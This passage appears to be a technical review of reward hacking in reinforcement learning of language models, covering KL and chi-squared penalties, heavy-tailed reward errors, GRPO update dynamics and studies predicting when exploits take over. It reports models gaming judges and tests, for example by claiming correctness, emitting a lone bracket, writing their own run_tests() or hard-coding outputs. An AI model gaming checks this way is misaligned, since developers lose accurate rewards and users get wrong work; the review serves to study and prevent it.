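| 0.02 | 4.38 | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 6.86 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 100% |

With the original scores, the method works about as well as a tuned quantilizer or best-of-n. The best β is about 0.11, and any value from 0.05 to 0.19 gives more than 90% good solutions.

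In the last column, the exploits score 2.0 instead of 1.0. At β = 0.1, this raises their share from 2.6% to 99.8%. Even the best β, now about 0.30, gives only 54% good solutions. The same change has no effect on a quantilizer or on best-of-n.

### Why an average penalty is weak against rare exploits

One enormous likelihood ratio adds little to an average of logarithms. Suppose the base model produces a certain exploit once in a million draws, and a trained policy produces it half the time, with everything else in its original proportions. The divergence is

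0.5 × ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2 nats.

A quantilizer with q = 1/500 has the same divergence, because ln 500 is about 6.2. But it makes no solution more than 500 times as probable as it is under the base model, so it returns the exploit at most 0.05% of the time. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the divergence of a policy that produces it half the time would rise only from 6.2 to 9.7 nats.

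For the optimal policy to put half its probability on the one-in-a-million exploit, the exploit must score about 13.8β more than the other solutions. At β = 0.1 that gap is about 1.4, which is impossible if scores lie between 0 and 1. In general, if scores span a range R, the likelihood ratio between the optimal policy and the base model cannot exceed exp(R/β). The quantilizer has a similar cap, but this one is loose. For R = 1, it is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. Reward models often have no fixed maximum score, in which case there may be no cap.

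### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the case where the reward has no maximum. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, which can be heavy-tailed or light-tailed. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* if that probability falls at least exponentially, as it does for a normal distribution.

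Their central theorem is that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. To construct such a policy, they pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for a chosen constant c, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of t. The solutions above t then contribute at least c to the average score, however large t is. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/base probability of exceeding t). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

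For example, let the base probability of a score above t be 1/t³, and let c be 10. At t = 1,000, the policy raises this probability from one in a billion to one in 100, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it raises the probability to only one in 100,000, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a base probability of e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

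Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base model. If the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward therefore stays close to the base model's while the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The formula for the optimum also fails, because Z is infinite for every β.

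Light-tailed errors can be harmless if they are independent of the true reward under the base model. The weight exp((true reward + error)/β) is the product of one factor for the true reward and another for the error, so under independence, training shifts the true reward upwards just as it would without any error. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward then grows without limit as β falls towards zero, provided it has no maximum and the tails are light enough for the optimum to exist at every β.

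Independence is a strong assumption. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from this band, so the true reward stops rising as the score increases. The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0, but it is 1, because the highest scores come mostly from the top of the band.

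To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the small model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

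Random samples provide little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while raising average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the space, so it does not rule out better exploits.

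True reward also declines when developers optimize against light-tailed reward models, so the tails alone do not explain the decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true reward, so that features which raise the error also make a response worse. They also note that the low-divergence policies in their theorem are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may well find others. Bounding the score prevents the catastrophic case but can introduce a new error. For example, an agent that trades stocks on a capped reward has no reason to care about the size of a huge loss.

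Later work has mostly changed the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α,

(1/(α − 1)) × ln Σ B(y) × (likelihood ratio)^α.

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, which a quantilizer caps. For any order above 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the rise in average proxy reward, if the probability of a score above t falls like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. These tails can be heavy, but they exclude power laws such as 1/t³. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. For order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the analysis of best-of-n covers any score with finite variance.

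The theorem limits inflation of the proxy reward but does not show that true reward improves. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, higher orders brought the proxy reward closer to a reference reward than KL did. But they had to make the training scores heavy-tailed artificially or attack the reward model, because common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the tail separately for each prompt, so classifying a whole reward model as heavy- or light-tailed may be too coarse. It assumes a maximum score and uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to that maximum.

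### Chi-squared penalties

The *chi-squared divergence* is the average likelihood ratio under the new distribution, minus 1. It averages the ratio itself, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm, so rare outputs weigh far more. The policy that produces a one-in-a-million exploit half the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000, while the quantilizer with the same KL divergence has a chi-squared divergence of 499.

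The best policy under this penalty uses the same linear weights as InferenceTimePessimism, the sampling algorithm by Huang and colleagues that returned 1.7% exploits in variant B. If the exploits score 2.0, their share rises to about 9%, compared with 99.8% under the KL penalty at β = 0.1.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, brought this penalty into training. It modifies Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization represents the reward of a response by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The modified version adds the ratio itself to that logarithm, a one-line code change that combines the KL and chi-squared penalties.

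The added term can reduce the amount of data the method needs. With KL regularization alone, that amount can depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the model could learn, but with the added term it depends on the coefficient of the good policy the developer wants to match. In variant B, the coefficient is 10 for a policy that returns only good solutions and 1,000 for one that returns only exploits. The preference data therefore need to cover the good solutions well, but not the exploits. The proof assumes that the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the responses' true rewards. For more general preferences, the same paper proves that no method can have this guarantee.

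### Scores that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives the strength of a chi-squared penalty from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the base policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimizing a positively correlated proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

Their proof measures each reward in standard deviations from its base average. It splits the proxy into ρ times the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimization can raise the average error by at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Therefore

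true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

In variant B the correlation is 0.993. The bound guarantees a true reward of about 0.90 for a policy that keeps the top 10.1% of solutions, but nothing above zero for a policy that returns only exploits, whose actual true reward is zero. A proxy can therefore correlate very highly with true reward on ordinary samples and still fail completely under strong optimization. Under the penalty that follows from the bound, √χ² times the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), the best policy returns 98.1% good solutions and 1.9% exploits.

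Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. In one, a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster. In the language model environment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy.

The researchers also varied what the penalty compares. A penalty on *actions* compares the choices two policies make in a given situation, while a penalty on *occupancy* compares how often they end up in each situation and take each action there. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response. In the glucose task, however, slightly smaller insulin doses at each step led to very different blood sugar levels.

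The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
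| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. Comparing occupancy instead of actions made a large difference in the glucose task, while switching from KL to chi-squared clearly helped only in the gridworld. For the language model, the 0.13 gap is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The researchers also used the true reward to choose each penalty strength, and a developer usually cannot observe the true reward.

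Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask which policy does best if an adversary may choose the true reward from all those with correlation ρ. The worst case has a closed form:

true gain ≥ ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²),

where m is the proxy gain in standard deviations. Subtracting m² helps because part of any shift simply follows the proxy, and the correlation already determines what that part is worth. For the policy that keeps the top 10.1% in variant B, the guaranteed true reward rises from 0.90 to 0.988, and the actual figure is 0.990. The bound is this tight because the example has only three classes of solution, which leaves the adversary few choices.

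In experiments on the same kinds of environment, the robust method had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on true reward. The first result is partly by design, because the robust method maximizes worst-case return. Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method undertrained the small neural network it uses to estimate likelihood ratios. Training the network more made the policy spend less time in situations that the base policy never reached. The correlation remains hard to know, and Liu and colleagues chose values between 0.3 and 0.9 by searching for the best worst-case return.

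### When the base model only imitates a trusted policy

All these penalties measure distance from a base model, which only approximates the behaviour of the people it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to the base model and still do things those people would never do.

A careful imitator cannot be certain how people would act in situations its data do not cover, so it gives some probability to many actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can amplify these actions. The imitator's uncertainty about people thus creates exploit density that is absent from human behavior.

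Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then switches to maximizing the reward. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The data cannot reduce that ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far.

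A policy that waits for the event and then maximizes the reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits over its lifetime. If Δ is 20 bits, the bound is about 14 nats. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

One experiment illustrated the mechanism using Mixtral, an older open language model, as both the base policy and part of the environment. The trained agent played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. The researchers limited the total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

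With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Nearly all the divergence came from the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicted more silence once the pattern had begun. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent produced the same result less reliably. A policy can always show a behaviour within 10 nats if the base model shows it with a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

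The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour incurs only a small KL penalty even when it is unlike human behaviour. The argument about advanced systems also requires that policies with nearly maximal reward are usually simple, which the experiment does not test. The theorem also concerns an imitator that no computer can run.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. If the set includes a correct model of the people, a policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. The imitator then gives zero probability to any action they would never take, so no finite KL budget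 allows that action. In theory the requests for help become rare over time, but nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator when the paper appeared.

### Correcting the score before training

A developer can also correct the score without changing the penalty or the base model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* considers a developer who uses a few expert labels to correct an automated judge before training against it. Ordinary base samples tend to miss rare exploits, so the paper's method, *envelope sampling*, looks for outputs that training could make common.

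The method assumes that the true reward is within a fairly small distance of the judge's score. For each output, the method takes the highest probability that training on any reward within that distance could give it. These maximum probabilities, scaled to add up to 1, form the *envelope*, and the developer draws the outputs to label from it. In practice, the developer trains a model against the uncorrected judge, samples from that model, and accepts its less probable outputs more often. The envelope has the smallest worst-case gap in coverage of any sampling distribution, which means that no output that training might favour is too rare in it.

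In the paper's calculation, there are K equally likely exploits with a total density of ε. Finding them all takes on the order of (K/ε) ln K labels when sampling from the base model, but only K ln K when sampling from the envelope. In the running example, where the exploit density is 0.1%, sampling from the envelope takes about a thousandth as many labels.

In one experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an automated auditor scored them for completeness. The auditor rewarded notes that listed vital signs, even invented ones. A stronger language model stood in for a physician and labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the auditor's instructions. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. When the eight notes came from the base model, that share rose to 19.8% after 128 training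 updates, and the reference model's quality rating fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0% and the rating rose to 0.658.

The other experiment used trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong answer. The model agreed with the user on 3.1% of them, but the judge rewarded agreement. The researchers allowed only two outputs per question, the correct answer and the user's, so they could calculate the optimum of KL-regularized training exactly. Training against the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. When the judge was corrected with 256 labels from the base model, the error rate was still above 33%, and with 256 from the envelope it was 2.1%. Collecting all the labels took more than 14,000 draws from the base model and about 450 from the envelope.

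The first experiment depends on a language model's judgment in place of a physician's. The second isolates the effect of sampling, but it is much simpler than ordinary text generation. The assumption that the true reward is close to the judge's score usually cannot be checked, and it is least likely to hold for the exploits that the judge overrates most.

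## How reinforcement learning finds and amplifies rare exploits

In reinforcement learning, each batch of samples comes from a model that earlier rewards have changed. If a judge rewards a rare exploit, the model produces it more often and collects more rewards for it in the next batch. The base model's exploit density is therefore only a starting value. How the density grows during training depends on how often the judge accepts the exploit and how many correct solutions compete with it.

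### Why small shares compound

In variant B of the running example, best-of-20 returns an exploit 2% of the time, however often the developer repeats it. Suppose the developer instead retrains the model to imitate the selected solutions, then applies best-of-20 to the new model. The second round starts from an exploit density of 2% and returns exploits 33% of the time. The third returns exploits almost every time, because three rounds of best-of-20 have the same effect as one round of best-of-8,000.

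*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) compares reinforcement learning on test results to natural selection. In its mathematical model, types of solution that score above the current average become more common and the others become rarer. If a test makes random errors but accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, the wrong solutions eventually die out, and the errors only slow this down. Training could then get past the precision ceiling that limits a satisficer, because correct solutions become more common in every round.

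Exploits, however, are systematic errors. The test in variant A accepts only 0.11% of wrong solutions, but it accepts the exploits every time, so a model can learn to produce them. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that whether errors are systematic or random matters more than how often they occur. In one experiment they describe, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

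Training can also change the ratio in variant A, where exploits and good solutions earn the same reward and selection keeps them at 1 to 100. In the model by Rad and colleagues, when several types of solution are equally good, the most common one displaces the rest because it is rewarded most often. If the good programs are all alike, they displace the exploit. But suppose the good 10% consists of 1,000 different programs with a probability of 0.01% each, while the exploit is always the same string. The exploit is then ten times as common as any single good program, so it would displace them if the model learned each solution separately.

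Language models do not learn each solution separately, because a reward for one response also affects similar ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that allows for this. For a test that accepts every correct solution, and training without a KL penalty, the exploits' share of accepted responses grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

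Here q is the exploits' current share of accepted responses. The vectors s_G, s_H and s_N are the average directions in which the parameters must move to make good solutions, exploits and rejected solutions more likely. The first term is positive if a parameter change that favours good solutions over rejected ones also favours exploits over good solutions. The second comes from the exploits' own rewards and grows with their share, so exploitation can accelerate once it has begun. If the model could adjust the probability of each class separately, but not the relative probabilities of solutions within a class, the condition would reduce to q > 1/2 and the 1% share in variant A would shrink.

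### Group-normalized updates

Most experiments on this subject use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and a judge or test scores the answers. Each answer then receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. With pass-or-fail rewards, if k of G answers pass, each accepted answer receives √((G − k)/k) and each rejected one −√(k/(G − k)). For a group of eight, this gives:

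| Accepted answers | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer | Strength of the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the update for a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average directions of the accepted and rejected answers. The last column comes from this identity. If an exploit is the only accepted answer in the group, it alone determines the accepted average. If it is one of seven accepted answers, the update is equally strong, but the exploit contributes only a seventh of that average.

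An accepted exploit therefore receives a larger advantage on a hard prompt, where few other answers pass. This comes mainly from subtracting the group average. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, still gives an exploit that passes alone seven times the advantage of one that passes with six others.

The division has a different effect in variant B, where it can make a small lead count as much as a large one. Suppose a group contains seven good solutions with a score of 0.9 and one exploit with a score of 1.0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so the exploit's advantage is 2.65, the same as if the other seven had scored zero.

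A group in which every answer gets the same reward produces no update. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight, based on solve rates in a large collection of mathematics problems. When a problem's solve rate is 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so an exploit that appears on such a problem usually doesn't have to compete with correct answers.

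### Exposure

An exploit pattern is rewarded only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's *exposure* as its production rate times its acceptance rate, both measured before training. This is the exploit density due to that pattern alone. They multiply it by 256, the number of responses per training step in their experiments, to get the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. All exposures given here are on that scale.

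They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with integer answers. The only reward came from a language-model judge that compared each answer with a reference. Before training, they used 471 problems to measure how often each of seven judges accepted each of the 14 patterns of degenerate answer. For 90% of the problems, for example, one judge accepted a bare claim that the answer was correct.

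Such answers occurred naturally in 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. To make exploitation possible within a short run, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. They made three starting models this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one model, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. Together the patterns made up about a quarter of the data.

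Of the 36 main runs, 24 were core runs that used four judges on both hard and easy problems. Another nine used three further judges on hard problems, and the remaining three had no added patterns. Each run had 300 steps and no KL penalty. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of outputs that showed it and passed the judge despite being wrong had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

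In all 12 runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The table compares exposure with other predictors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | First exploit correctly predicted, of 12 runs | AUROC, 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
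| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Production rate alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Low accuracy of the judge on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had the highest product of the two rates but not the highest value of either one. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. The researchers compared one judge with a version of it that others had fine-tuned to verify answers. The fine-tuned version was more accurate, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but it accepted a lone curly bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three hard-problem runs and the original in only one.

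The false-positive rate alone has a high AUROC partly because there were many patterns that the judges almost never accepted. The experiment also limited the doses to a 13-fold range. Natural production rates could differ by much more, in which case the false-positive rate alone would probably predict less well.

Exposure also predicted the time of the first exploitation. Fitted to the 12 runs, the relationship is approximately

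onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03,

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the number of steps. Before exploitation began, each pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. Extended to the natural rate of 0.03, the formula would give more than 10,000 steps, but nothing in the experiment tests it at such low exposures.

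Six further runs used a milder starting condition, with only two patterns that made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions about which pattern would be exploited first, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. Exploitation always began within the predicted range, but early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

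### Exploits that enter through fine-tuning data

A developer can raise the density of an exploit by accident. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on the o4-mini solutions that had passed their editable arithmetic test, then trained the models with GRPO. Exploits made up 1.2% of those solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its final attempts, although it had not learned to cheat when trained without this data. When the researchers removed the exploits before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout training, and the true reward reached about 0.78.

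The data influenced the type of exploit as well as its frequency. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model overrode the test, as in the examples it had seen. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number instead.

In a separate comparison with 2,000 examples per dataset, all three models tested began cheating earlier when exploits made up 10% or 20% of the data instead of 5%. But the share of exploits does not determine the outcome by itself. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the added patterns tended to fade during training unless the judge accepted them.

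### Hard and easy prompts

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty with 12 pairs of core runs that used the same judge and starting model. The original model solved 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. Exploitation occurred on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none. Some patterns were not exploited on easy problems despite exposures of up to 9.4, nearly five times the lowest exposure that led to exploitation elsewhere.

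The judges accepted 14.7% of the degenerate answers in both sets, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems. But an accepted exploit had a larger advantage on hard problems because fewer of the responses it competed with were accepted. Early in training, the judges that models could exploit accepted 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of those to easy ones. The calculated advantage of an accepted exploit was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, making it about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

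That comparison leaves out the exploits that the judge rejects, which count against a pattern. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f and an average response with probability a, the pattern's expected advantage is proportional to

(f − a) / √(a(1 − a)).

For a pattern with f = 60%, the formula gives 1.0 on hard prompts with a = 20% and −0.1 on easy prompts with a = 65%, so training on the easy prompts makes the pattern rarer although its exposure is unchanged. Multiplying the formula by the production rate raised the AUROC in the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

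Easy prompts don't stop a model from learning an exploit that can outscore a good answer. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a small Llama model wrote short texts under constraints such as using no commas. The model was rewarded for meeting the constraints, and a hidden part of the reward was for including the word "silver". When the model earned the constraint reward only by meeting every constraint, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. This took 47 steps with only the easiest constraint, which the model always met, and 77 steps with seven constraints that it could gradually learn to meet.

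The results for easy tasks differ because the rewards differ. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, as in variant A, a correct answer already earned full marks, so a degenerate answer could not score higher. In Prime Intellect's experiment, as in variant B, a text that met its constraints could still earn more by including the hidden word. Once every text met its constraints, only the hidden word could raise the reward further. Prime Intellect gives one onset figure per setting, so small differences, such as 38 versus 47 steps, may be due to chance.

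### Blocking one exploit and later takeovers

Removing the most exposed pattern may only let another take over. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, using a rule to block one pattern in each. In two runs they blocked the pattern that had originally come first, and a different one took over with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the same pattern came first as before.

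Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the average response 26% of the time, so the pattern gained almost nothing.

In six runs across all the experiments, a second exploit took off after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once one exploit makes up most of a group, the group average is close to that exploit's own acceptance rate. Only a pattern with a higher rate can then gain, and only if the model still produces it. In one run, the pattern with the higher rate had already disappeared from the outputs, and the first exploit stayed dominant.

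### Predicting when exploits dominate

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, study how long exploits take to dominate. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's responses are hacks. Their data come from 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the training recipe across runs, including the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt.

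Each run contains one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt states that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but does not supply the function, so the model can write its own. In the other 20, the model can earn full marks by hard-coding the outputs of the examples in the prompt.

The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more often at the start took much longer to reach 50%, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different recipes. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that takes the recipe into account. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else, with starting values estimated from samples of the untrained model. Each simulated step has four parts:

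1. The recipe determines the prompts and the number of responses to each.
2. The simulator draws outcomes at random from the current probabilities.
3. It compares the reward of each outcome with the average for that prompt, as GRPO does.
4. It adjusts the log-odds of correct solutions and hacks on all prompts, including those not in the batch.

In the fourth part, a rewarded hack on one prompt can make hacks more likely on others. The simulator learns the strength of these influences from real training runs, called reference runs, in which a detector has labelled every response.

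For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of the smaller model under a single recipe. They then ran 100 simulations of each of eight recipes to predict the median onset for the larger model. These predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5%, so onsets varied quite a lot even between runs of the same recipe. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the real runs.

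One of the eight recipes, with a low learning rate, has an error of exactly zero for both methods. This is probably because its runs never reached 50%, in which case Deng and colleagues record the run's length as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. For the early onsets that a cautious developer would worry about most, the simulator was only about as accurate as the five real runs.

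A developer can use such predictions to choose a training recipe. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to select four prompt orders and tested them in real training. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and the rate of correct solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Starting with easy prompts led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest this is because the hard prompts are left until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Drawing more responses per prompt could also make onset earlier.

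### Reconciling the two results

Exposure can predict which exploit comes first even if the initial hacking rate does not predict when hacking dominates. Lyu and colleagues compare patterns within a run, which share the same learning rate, prompts and number of responses, while Deng and colleagues compare runs in which these settings differ.

Some effects of the training recipe follow from how often the model produces exploits that get rewarded. In the runs by Deng and colleagues, increasing responses per prompt from 16 to 64 raises the total per step from 256 to 1,024, which quadruples the expected number of rewarded exploits if the initial rate is the same. The order of prompts determines how much competition exploits face at each stage. The learning rate determines how far each reward moves the model.

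The initial hacking rate in SimHack also differs from exposure because it counts attempted hacks that earn no reward and working solutions that include an overly lenient test function but would have earned full marks anyway. Neither group tested whether exposure predicts onset in these runs.

The definition of onset matters too. Deng and colleagues cite Jessica Li's Prime Intellect article as evidence that initial frequency is informative. In one of the article's experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different hidden word.

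| Hidden word | Initial frequency | Steps until half of stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Forgotten" starts out 25 times as frequent as "copper", but it reaches half of the stories only about four times as fast. Under the formula by Lyu and colleagues, it would be about 28 times as fast. That formula gives the time needed for an increase of five percentage points, and most of that time is spent collecting the first few hundred rewards. The time to reach 50% also includes a phase of rapid growth, whose length depends roughly on the logarithm of the starting frequency.

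The training recipe makes an even larger difference. With 128 responses per step, only about 0.2 responses per step earned the "Tuesday" reward at first, so by the formula, onset should take more than 1,400 steps. But the word was in 47.7% of stories by step 100. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher, so the figure of a few hundred rewards from one experiment does not apply to every recipe.

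Prime Intellect concludes that training can find any exploit, however rare, but takes longer to find rarer ones. The experiment supports this for exploits that appear in as few as about one in 600 responses. That is about 15 times the combined natural rate of the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied. All the reported frequencies are multiples of 1 in 640, so the estimate for "Tuesday" may be based on a single occurrence.

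### Exploits that do not spread

Some exploits earn rewards throughout training without becoming more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 MBPP tasks without a KL penalty. One group of runs used the original, weak tests as the reward, and a comparison group used the extra tests from MBPP+.

In the main experiment, the share of wrong programs among those rewarded stayed flat for 400 steps. It also stayed flat in one of two further model families and fell in the other. On new tasks, the models trained with the weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than those trained with the extra tests. An audit of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests found that about 48% were really wrong, so the failures were not all harmless artefacts of those tests.

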